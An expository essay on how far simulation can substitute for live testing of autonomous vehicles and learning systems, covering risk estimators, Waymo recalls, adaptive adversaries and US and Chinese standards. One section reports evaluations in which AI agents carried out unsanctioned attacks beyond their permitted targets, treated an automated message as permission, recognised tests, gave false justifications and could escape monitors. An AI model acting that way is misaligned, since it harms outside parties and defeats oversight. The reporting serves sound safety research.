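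Böhme's statistical claims hold for any fixed way of generating tests, even a heavily biased one, but they describe only what that generator will find. An adaptive search changes how it generates tests as it runs. When a fuzzer finds something new, it tries variations on that input, which makes related discoveries more likely. The standard estimate still averages over the earlier tests, when those discoveries were less likely.

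In 2018 Böhme considered this problem manageable. He ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate, with errors that shrank as testing continued. However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk when tests adapt. An engineer who stops as soon as the estimate falls below the permitted risk might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

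Researchers have since designed estimators for adaptive testing, but these also have large errors. Lee and Böhme compared three of them on eight programs, using 24-hour campaigns repeated 20 times. Typically, one estimator was about 2,600 times too low, and the other two, including their own, were about 70 and 33 times too high. Estimates that are too high are safer, but testers who relied on them would continue long after reaching their target.

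The same bias can arise in a virtual-real loop. Suppose the supply vehicle's testers run 9,000 simulated tests that involve pedestrians, and nine types occur exactly once. After a track trial on wet clay, the engineers correct the simulated friction, and the loop runs 1,000 tests on wet slopes, which add 41 types that occur once. Based on all 10,000 tests, an estimated 0.5% of the next tests will show something new, but based on the latest 1,000 alone, the estimate is about 4%. A search that steers away from earlier tests, as the inner loop of Ge and colleagues' algorithm does, can make the estimate too high, because fewer types get a chance to occur twice.

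Testers can avoid both distortions by setting aside a random sample of live missions that the loop neither chooses nor alters. They can then check whether the simulator could represent everything that mattered in each mission. If it could not do so for 12 of 1,000 missions, about 1.2% of operations involve something it cannot represent. If it could represent all 1,000, the testers can be 95% confident that this share is below 0.3%. To lower that limit to 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 live missions, as many as the trial the simulator was supposed to replace.

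### Koopman's heavy tail

Testing a car by driving it and fixing each failure assumes that serious surprises are few enough to work through. Philip Koopman (2018), a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions this assumption with two hypothetical worlds. In both, a car initially meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem that appears. The table adds the result the Good-Turing estimate would give.

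| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | nearly all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Estimated rate of new kinds | close to zero | one per 1.01 million miles |
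| Actual rate of surprises after repairs | close to zero | one per 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, about 1,000 repairs barely improve safety. Surprises there follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind is extremely rare but there are so many kinds that together they account for most of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety only by test driving and fixing the failures that occur.

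Koopman's slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution," and he does not claim to have measured the tail. The table shows that a developer could tell the two worlds apart by counting the kinds of surprise that occurred only once. But the developer would have to collect those counts on real roads, and in both worlds the car would meet about 1,000 unsafe surprises during the test.

The second world also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and one repair fixes a whole family. The billion miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and the rate of surprises would fall to one per 2.7 million miles. Koopman agrees that generalizing from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. How much it helps depends on whether learned systems fail in families, and the scattered failures of the driving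 program TFv6 suggest that engineers can't assume they do.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticizes industry safety standards for concentrating on identified hazards, although driverless vehicles operate in an open world. The international standard ISO 21448 does address unidentified hazards. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality," which means safety from hazards that arise without any part having broken, such as when low sun blinds a working camera.

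Under ISO 21448, developers classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a research review, describes their goal as minimizing the unknown hazardous scenarios. Reducing the number of these scenarios does not necessarily reduce the risk proportionally because, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out, risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. Developers have to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they must also monitor vehicles in service, for example to check whether they estimated the remaining risk accurately.

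The standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figure for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Some of its basic terms are also ambiguous. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds two possible readings of "hazardous event," so two developers might count different things and both claim to follow the standard.

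*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) quantifies what a data set may be missing by treating it as a coupon collector's problem. It adds an imaginary category with a chosen probability, then estimates how many scenarios a team must draw to see every category, including the imaginary one, at least once. A data set of that size should, at the chosen confidence, contain every category at least as common as the imaginary one.

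For the supply vehicle, finding a single category that occurs once in 10,000 missions with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 missions. Finding all of 100 such categories takes about 75,800. Even then, the team might have missed a heavy tail of rarer categories. If 10,000 others each occurred once in ten million missions, together they would make up one mission in 1,000, but the data would contain fewer than 1% of them. The Good-Turing estimate would detect this tail, because about 75 of these categories would have occurred exactly once. An authority that wants to limit the total risk should therefore ask for the estimated share of unseen situations as well as a completeness claim.

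### Two robotaxi failures

Koopman's surprises can be ordinary, and they don't have to involve a factor missing from the simulator. Two failures of Waymo's robotaxis, which the company also tests in simulation, are examples. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

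In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after first stopping for them. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

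The situation was therefore foreseen, and Waymo had even written features with school buses in mind. The company doesn't state in the recall report whether it tested the August release on a car waiting at a stopped bus, so it's unclear from the public record whether that combination went untested or passed a test it should have failed. Waymo found the first known case by monitoring its cars in service. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behavior, but no collisions.

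Waymo installed the repair on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, "following successful validation." But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA was reviewing happened after the company said the repair was complete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

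The later incidents may not all have the same cause as the earlier ones. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A simulation of the car alone would not have included the assistant's error.

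This weakens the idea that a vehicle can handle novel situations by asking for help. Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, but he wants the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. If 0.5% of supply missions were novel and the remote operator made a dangerous mistake in one in 20 of them, novelty alone would cause 2.5 failures per 10,000 missions, two and a half times the limit.

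The second failure occurred on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Here too the situation was foreseen, since the software could detect potentially impassable flooding, but the car responded wrongly. Waymo again doesn't state whether it had tested that response on faster roads.

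Waymo narrowed the operational domain while it worked on a permanent repair, restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. As with the supply vehicle and the low sun, somebody first had to identify the danger, and in this case that took a failure on a public road.

A simulator with school buses, flooded roads and the actual driving software could in principle have produced both robotaxi failures. They are therefore better evidence for searching unlisted combinations of factors than for the claim that simulators cannot represent the factors that matter. But two recalls by one company are a biased sample of failures, because a recall requires someone to notice the problem and identify what the vehicles have in common.

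## What if the system, its group or its opponent changes after the test?

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software update, so the miles they had driven before the update were evidence about a different version. A vehicle that keeps learning in service changes without an update, so its developer doesn't choose when it changes. Even a vehicle that never changes can join a new convoy or face an enemy who has studied it.

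### Learning after approval

Suppose the supply vehicle adjusts its own software after each mission. If pᵢ is its chance of a dangerous failure on mission i, the chance that n missions all end safely is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

After 29,956 safe missions, the army can still be 95% confident that the failure rate averaged below one in 10,000 during the trial, but the rate may be higher now. Suppose the vehicle fails once in a million missions for the first 29,000, then learns a behavior that raises the rate to one in 1,000. It has a 37% chance of finishing the trial without a failure. The army would then be right about the average but would send out a vehicle that fails at ten times the one-in-10,000 limit.

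If each of the army's 20 vehicles learns only from its own missions, they become 20 different systems. Each then has a record of about 1,500 missions, and the army has no good reason to add those records together.

Some Chinese researchers want vehicles to keep learning anyway. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "self-evolving" vehicles that store experience and use it to improve, as human drivers do. Such vehicles need a supply of hard cases, so the team trained an adversarial simulated car whose aggressiveness they can set between 0 and 1. At 0.2 it barely disturbed the vehicle behind it, at 0.5 it cut in sharply and kept changing speed, and at 0.8 it caused a collision.

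This is useful for training, but the scale depends on the vehicle. Yang and colleagues trained the hostile car against one driving program, and a setting of 0.8 becomes easier for a vehicle that has learned to cope with it. Unless testers retrain the hostile car, they test the vehicle only against tactics that worked on its earlier version.

Aviation regulators treat learning after approval as a separate problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and wants a different assurance method for each. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the agency accepts that developers can assure learned AI during design and validation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance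 and weaken its "original safety profile."

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. A summary on the blog 120magl, a weak source for a legal text, lists online learning systems as excluded. If that is right, developers could not use these specifications to gain approval for an aircraft system that learns in flight, but the exclusion would not itself ban such systems.

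Freezing the software also has a drawback. If villagers start using a new kind of cart, a frozen camera system will keep misjudging it until someone installs an update. A possible compromise is to let the vehicle learn only quantities that testers can bound, such as road friction within a range over which engineers have already checked its braking. Nobody can set such a range for the parameters of a camera network, because few of those parameters have a plain meaning.

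### Why tests of single vehicles don't settle group behavior

If three supply vehicles reach a junction of three roads at the same moment and each yields to the vehicle on its right, each waits for another and none moves. When only two arrive, one has nobody on its right and goes first, so a team could test every vehicle alone and every possible pair without seeing the problem.

The next table shows how quickly the possibilities grow if each vehicle can drive on, slow down, stop or reverse.

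| Vehicles | Pairs | Groups of three | Combinations of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1.1 trillion |

These counts somewhat overstate the testing needed. Identical vehicles can swap places without creating a new case, and a vehicle in a convoy reacts mainly to its neighbors. Designers can also limit the interactions. If each vehicle in a line of 20 responds only to the one in front, there are 19 links instead of 190. But disturbances can still travel down the line, as they did in the IMPACT experiment, where drivers overcorrected after the lead vehicle braked.

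Designers of drone swarms can't limit interactions so freely, because a swarm's usefulness comes from them. Liang and colleagues argue that a swarm's capability depends on how its aircraft are arranged and on the battlefield around them, as well as on what each aircraft can do. In their research on detecting stealth aircraft, the best results came from arrangements with about four receivers per transmitter, a ratio that no single aircraft has. They conclude that testers should assess the whole swarm repeatedly, in motion and against opposition, instead of adding up scores for its parts.

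In 2020, researchers found almost noChinese work on assessing cooperation in combat. Most demonstrations used an environment built for one application and one algorithm. The parallel-battlefield designs came later and address part of this gap.

Liang and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a swarm's communication network survives losses. They give each drone a share of influence, Sᵢ, based on how many links it has and how much less efficient the network becomes without it. The measure is

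D = −(S₁ ln S₁ + S₂ ln S₂ + … + Sₙ ln Sₙ)

The measure is highest when every drone has equal influence, reaching ln 100, or about 4.61, for 100 drones. Two randomly arranged swarms of 100 simulated drones scored 4.41 and 4.49, roughly what 82 and 89 drones with equal influence would score, respectively. The swarm with the higher score stayed better connected as drones dropped out. This is weak evidence for the measure because it comes from only two simulated swarms and no real flights.

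The intersection test on the *VP-AutoTest* platform offers a useful comparison with physical machines, although it involved only six real cars. One car braked gently and made another stop abruptly. Testing the first car alone would have shown no fault.

### Opponents who adapt to what was tested

In the same swarms, Liang and colleagues found that the largest connected group shrank gradually when they removed drones at random, but much faster when they removed them as a deliberate attacker would. A trial in which drones fail by chance would therefore overstate how well the network would survive an enemy who can tell which drones keep it connected.

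Let A be the set of strategies open to a simulated opponent and B the larger set open to a real one. If p(s) is the vehicle's failure rate against strategy s, then

highest p(s) in A ≤ highest p(s) in B

Even a perfect search of A gives only a lower bound on how badly the vehicle could perform, but certification requires an upper bound.

In practice A can be very small. Yang and colleagues trained a hostile car that receives five numbers and controls two. It learned to overtake the tested vehicle, cut in and then block its path. Further training could not teach it to hang a camouflage net across the road or jam a radio, because it has no way to do either.

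Repairs also help less against an opponent who adapts. Suppose three tricks make the supply vehicle fail in 20%, 12% and 5% of encounters. If the tricks turned up equally often by chance, repairing the first would lower the average failure rate from 12.3% to 5.7%, a cut of more than half. An enemy who always uses the best trick would switch to the second, and the rate would fall only from 20% to 12%.

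A simulated opponent is still valuable because testers can retrain it after each repair and may find the next trick before the enemy does. Live exercises can add tricks that the simulator lacks, if the people playing the enemy are free to improvise. Both methods expand the set of known strategies, but a clever enemy will look for strategies outside it.

An enemy can also exploit learning. If harmless piles of brush keep appearing on the supply road, a vehicle that learns in service may start driving through them, while one with learning turned off would still stop. The enemy can then hide a concrete block in the next pile.

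### A simulation that exposed unrequested attacks

Language models provide the best recent evidence that simulation can reveal unspecified behavior. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The institute's *Incident Report* describes how some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations unconnected to the test.

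The institute then built a simulation to measure how often this happens. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra difficult security challenges, each with a list of the computers the model was allowed to attack. Another language model generated the response to every command, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did reached a real system. The team ran each of 100 written scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns.

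Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on outside software that it had no permission to touch. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. None of the suggested next steps in the scenarios mentioned such an attack.

This supports the Chinese researchers' hope for open-ended testing. A conventional driving simulator varies parameters that engineers have chosen, while a language model can improvise a reply to an action nobody planned for. Some of the behavior was also new. In the ten scenarios that had drawn the most violations in early tests, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and received only a standard automated message telling it to use its best judgment. It treated that message as approval in 44% of runs. The two older models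 never asked, so a tester relying on experience with them would have had little reason to test for this.

However, the discovery was partly expected, because Souly and colleagues had modeled the scenarios on past incidents and told the program that wrote them what kinds of situation tend to produce the behavior. Help Net Security reports that the institute calls spotting failures with no precedent in earlier models an "urgent and open technical question."

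The percentage applies only to this set-up. In the ten scenarios just mentioned, Astra made the most serious kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. If those ten count for a tenth of the overall result, the rate in the other 90 was about 27%. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed was out of scope reduced the number in the ten scenarios to 4 of 49 runs. The team had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, which would raise the rate, while some runs ended before an attack could finish, which would lower it. The scenarios were not a sample of actual use, so the result can't be used as a failure rate in service.

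### Systems that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. Researchers measure this recognition mostly from the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the institute's simulation on eight models and distinguished two kinds of recognition. A model may attack more if it identifies its surroundings as simulated, since nobody can get hurt, but less if it identifies the exercise as a test of its conduct.

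How much the first kind could distort a result depends on how common it is. If r is the share of runs in which a model states that the results of its commands are fabricated, a is the attack rate in those runs and b is the attack rate in the rest, then

overall attack rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The last column of the table gives the values of b that fit the published figures, whatever a may be.

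| Model | Attack rate | Runs in which it called results fabricated | Possible attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | under 10% | 56% to 67% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | 89% | 0% to 100% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | under 10% | 0% to 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | 24% | 0% to 9% |

We cannot tell from Astra's overall rate alone how the model behaves when it does not call the results fabricated. Such statements could have changed the result for Mythos 5 only slightly. The simulation also did not cause Mythos 5's behavior, because the same model had already attacked real people in the original incident.

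The second kind of recognition makes good results hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did. But their reasoning also raised the possibility of a test of their conduct much more often than that of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests.

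A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct in 45% of runs, although the question may have prompted some of those answers. Written reasoning can exaggerate recognition too. Souly and colleagues found Astra dismissing a file fingerprint as fake because it supposedly had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. Such claims may be excuses for an attack rather than its cause.

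Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person. With enough of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 included, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

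In April 2026, UK AISI advised caution with its test results because models increasingly recognize tests and the tests cover few kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

None of these experiments involved a vehicle or a weapon, so applying their results to either is an inference. That inference is strongest for a machine that uses a language model to plan its missions, because the model could notice an implausible map or a radio message that repeats word for word. A camera network doesn't reason about tests, but training can still teach it to behave differently in them. If the simulated pedestrians in the supply vehicle's training always step into the road and the real ones mostly wait, the network may learn to brake in response to how simulated people look. It would then do well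 in every virtual-real test and worse on the road.

### Can continuous testing keep up?

Chinese designers propose to continue parallel testing throughout a system's service life, which is a sensible response to change. Before each update, testers could run the old and new versions through the same 30,000 simulated missions and examine every mission that ends differently. If the new version drove past something the old version stopped for, testers would notice immediately, provided the simulator can represent the situation.

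For everything else, the army has to watch real missions, and how quickly it notices a change depends on which events it counts. Suppose the supply vehicle's failure rate rises to one in 1,000 missions, ten times the limit. At 60 missions a day, the first failure, which is itself an accident, takes about 17 days on average, and there is a 5% chance that none has occurred after 50 days. The army can detect a change sooner by counting less serious events. If the share of missions with hard braking doubles from 5% to 10%, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the increase within about 150 missions, or two and a half days. However, counting hard braking misses failures in which the vehicle mistakes a person for part of a wall, because it doesn't brake hard in those cases.

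Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose the loop produces a new version every week, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing its trial by luck. Over a year, the chance that at least one passes is 93%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the army would have to require about 69,500 failure-free missions from each version instead of 29,956. A simulator can run that many in a week, but live trials at 60 missions a day would take more than three years.

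Watching real missions partly avoids the problem of the system recognizing a test, since it is doing its actual job, but the monitor can still be fooled. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. The supply vehicle's own log has a similar weakness, so the army would do better to install a separate camera and have people review a random sample of missions.

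Continuous testing is likely to work worst in war, when it matters most. Vehicles that the enemy destroys may send back no data, so the record will overrepresent the missions that went well. The enemy can change tactics within days, while engineers have to recognize the new tactic, model it, fix the software and test the fix. Until they finish, the army can stop operating in the conditions where the failures occur, as Waymo did after its car drove into floodwater, but only if it can identify those conditions.

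## What do military and civil authorities accept as proof?

US, Chinese and United Nations authorities accept simulated results as part of the evidence for a learning-enabled system, but their main public rules don't allow simulation to entirely replace live testing. The authorities differ in how they check the simulator, how they treat unexpected behavior, and what they require after approval.

### Where simulation may stand in for live tests

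The US Department of Defense divides testing into developmental and operational testing. According to the National Academies, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its contract, while operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it in the planned environment. Operational testing would address whether the supply vehicle fails less than once in 10,000 real missions.

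Federal law bars a major weapons program from entering full production until it has completed operational testing, and under that law an assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count as operational testing.

Within that limit, the Department of Defense allows model results to take the place of live data that an operational test would need. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy, and *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies it to all models used this way, including digital twins and mixtures of live and virtual equipment. Before the results count, the military's test agency must accredit the model, which means formally accepting it for a stated use. The table applies the main rules to the supply vehicle.

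| Rule | Consequence for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Testers may simulate enemies they don't have, and situations too large or dangerous to stage. | They may simulate an ambush, or a child running into the road. |
| Accreditation covers only the conditions in which testers have validated the model. | A model validated on dry roads does not count for mud. |
| Testers may not validate a model with data that engineers used to build or fit it. | The stops that engineers used to correct the friction cannot show that the friction is now right. |
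| Physical laws may extend live results to untested conditions if testers quantify the uncertainty. | The braking law can predict stops from other speeds, but no such law predicts what the camera system will recognize. |
| A lack of live data may prevent accreditation. | Simulated missions in dust may count for nothing until someone has driven in dust. |

The last rule can take years to satisfy. Suppose 5% of missions meet thick dust, and failures in all other missions account for half of the permitted one in 10,000. The vehicle may then fail in at most one of every 1,000 dusty missions. Showing this takes about 3,000 live missions in dust without a failure. At 60 missions a day, only three of them dusty, the army would need 1,000 days. It could instead create dust on a test track, if the track reproduces the rest of the mission well enough, or keep the vehicle off dusty roads.

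Testers must also estimate both the random error, which shrinks as they add runs, and the model's systematic error, such as when a simulated camera shows objects that dust would hide from a real one.

Under the manual, testers who have no live data to compare with the model may examine how sensitive it is to its assumptions, compare it with a more detailed model, or ask experts what can still be learned from it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the testing of selected programs, may also waive the rule that accreditation must come before the official simulated runs.

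The department requires testers to validate the connections between models as well as the models themselves, because models accredited separately may have assumptions that conflict when they run together. For example, if the model of one supply vehicle reports its position every second and the model of another is designed to receive it ten times a second, a near-collision between the vehicles may be an artifact of the mismatch.

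American testers must also predict a result, test it live, and use the difference to refine the model, much as in parallel testing. In its report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E wrote that digital models "must be coupled with live data collection" to keep them realistic. The American rules go further by forbidding testers to check the model against the data used to correct it and by requiring an accrediting agency separate from the developer. Chinese designers could add both requirements to parallel testing without changing the rest of the method.

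### What the Pentagon requires of learned systems

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under this manual, simulation "complements" live data. Testers are to combine live, virtual and constructive elements to explore the conditions of use, look for failures, and safely test the system when parts of it are damaged or degraded. They must also plan how to test rare and dangerous conditions. These tasks are mostly discovery, which combined testing is well suited to.

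The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department plans to include them when test procedures mature. The manual covers the supply vehicle's camera network, which learned from labeled images, but it would not cover the vehicle's route planner if the planner had learned by trial and error against a simulated enemy. The department's most specific rules for testing AI therefore exclude many of the systems for which parallel testing looks most attractive, including AI fighter pilots trained by trial and error and mission planners built on language models.

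For the systems it does cover, the department requires a set of test data that developers never see. These data must represent actual operations and include examples unlike those used in training. They may be partly synthetic, and they should grow over time. Withholding the data addresses the problem of a vehicle that has learned to pass its tests. For the supply vehicle, testers could withhold several hundred encounters filmed on the real road and add new ones each season.

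Testers must also "characterize" emergent behavior as a system learns and changes, and record anything unexpected, but they don't have to show how much unexpected behavior remains. A tester who finds that two supply vehicles block each other in a cutting, describes the deadlock and reports it has met the requirement, even if ten others are still undiscovered.

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, is broader. The 2023 version calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and for weapons that minimize the probability and consequences of failure. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Later changes to a weapon require new testing. The Department of Defense (2025) still listed the directive among its governing policies in its guidebook on autonomous systems. The directive would not apply to the unarmed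 supply vehicle unless the army added a gun that selected its own targets.

The word "minimize" sets no numerical limit, and neither the AI manual nor the directive gives a general failure limit or a minimum number of missions. This is reasonable for rules that must cover both translation software and missiles, but it means each program must choose and defend its own limit.

The written rules are also ahead of practice. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force lacked a standard, repeatable way to test AI-enabled systems, and urged it to put a senior official in charge of the problem. The manuals, published the next year, supply part of what was missing. But *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, still describes the necessary tools and methods as emerging and says comprehensive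 testing has become challenging for many AI components.

Even a good score on a component may mislead. A camera system that recognizes 99.9% of people in a test set could still be dangerous if most of the people it misses are standing in the road against a low sun. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, warned in a report on military testing that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, so it recommends revising the measures as testers learn more (CNAS, 2025).

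Enforcement has become harder too. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E's staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Testing continues because the military services have their own test agencies, but DOT&E approves the plan for using simulation in the programs it oversees and independently analyzes the results. A smaller staff has less time to notice that a model was validated in the wrong conditions.

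### Three Chinese association standards

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has published little about when simulated results may count toward approval. Its regulation on equipment testing took effect on February 10, 2022, and covers performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service, according to Chinese state media.

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, issued three relevant standards in late 2025. These are voluntary association standards, which bind the PLA or a civil regulator only if a contract or another rule requires compliance. The standards are useful evidence of what Chinese testers consider good practice, because their drafters include universities, shipbuilding institutes and a software evaluation center of the Chinese arms industry.

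The CICC standard *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) covers the verification of groups of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Testing moves from digital simulation to real hardware connected to a simulator, and then to physical trials, with a review before each step. Simulation doesn't replace the physical trials. The final report must compare results across the stages, but the standard doesn't limit how far they may differ or set a minimum number of runs.

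Physical trials include tests of how machines search together, surround a moving target and operate under electronic jamming. Testers must cover message delays of 50 milliseconds to two seconds, loss of satellite navigation and the failure of individual machines. These conditions are demanding, but testers choose them in advance. For example, they measure how well a system detects anomalies by using anomalies they introduced themselves.

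The weather requirement shows how much a preset list can leave out. Testers must cover at least a clear day, rain at dusk and fog at night. That minimum includes only three of the nine possible combinations of weather and light. It omits clear weather at dusk, when the supply vehicle would face the low sun. If the vehicle does badly in fog at night, testers who ran only the minimum can't tell whether the fog or the darkness caused the problem.

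The measures can also miss unplanned group behavior. One measure is the share of decisions that fully match the expected plan for cooperation. In the three-way deadlock at a junction, every supply vehicle follows the plan, so all three could score 100% while none moves. Other measures, such as the share of tasks completed, would reveal the deadlock, but only if the testers had included such a junction.

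CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) comes closer to addressing unspecified behavior. It applies to systems in open, uncertain environments and calls for tests under extreme conditions and combinations of disturbances. It also describes tests with rare events, data that differ from the training data, and generated inputs meant to provoke new behavior. When a system's output is uncertain, the system needs a fallback, such as a more cautious decision or human review. Developers must keep an earlier stable version they can restore, and must reassess the system when data or conditions change.

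These requirements treat unspecified behavior as something to look for and react to, but the standard's failure measures don't show how much of it might remain. One measure divides failures by the number of requests the system handled, so it gives zero whether the supply vehicle completes 50 missions without a failure or 30,000. At 95% confidence, however, 50 missions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The standard discusses the uncertainty of a model's individual predictions at length but gives no confidence limit for the system's failure rate.

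CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) measures how thoroughly and repeatably people can test a system. Several of its scores depend on a list:

coverage of key scenarios = key scenarios tested / key scenarios planned

Similar formulas divide the number of faults introduced by the number already known, and the number of attacks tried by the number planned. If the army plans 40 key scenarios for the supply vehicle and tests them all, its coverage is 100%, even if nobody thought of the villager carrying a metal sheet. If a live trial then reveals this scenario and the testers add it to the plan, coverage falls to 40 out of 41, or about 98%, until they test it. A team that looks harder for missing scenarios can therefore temporarily score lower than one that doesn't look.

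The standard combines such scores into a grade from A to E, using weights chosen by experts. A combined score of 0.90 or above earns an A, which the standard describes as covering all key scenarios and fault types. An authority could conclude from an A that the system is easy to test, but not that it is safe. At least one formula also needs correcting, because the "probability of test data contamination" counts the runs in which contamination did not happen.

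The standards supply some of what the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study found missing. They give testers shared terms, a sequence of tests and a list of techniques. But none of the standards offers a way to certify behavior outside the tested conditions.

### Simulation, track and road in civil rules

China's civil rules for automated cars are more specific about the mix of evidence. In 2023 four ministries opened a pilot scheme that lets manufacturers seek approval for cars with automated driving and use them on selected public roads. Manufacturers must submit results from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, and support the simulation by comparing it with physical tests. China published recommended national standards for the track tests in 2022 and for the road tests in 2024.

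A simulator can run thousands of varied cut-ins, including crashes. A track test puts the real car through a few dangerous situations that testers can repeat. Road driving exposes the car to unscripted traffic, but testers cannot choose when a child runs into the road.

In December 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the first approvals, for one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, and limited both to narrow operational domains. The Changan car could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on designated roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing. These limits reduced what the evidence had to prove.

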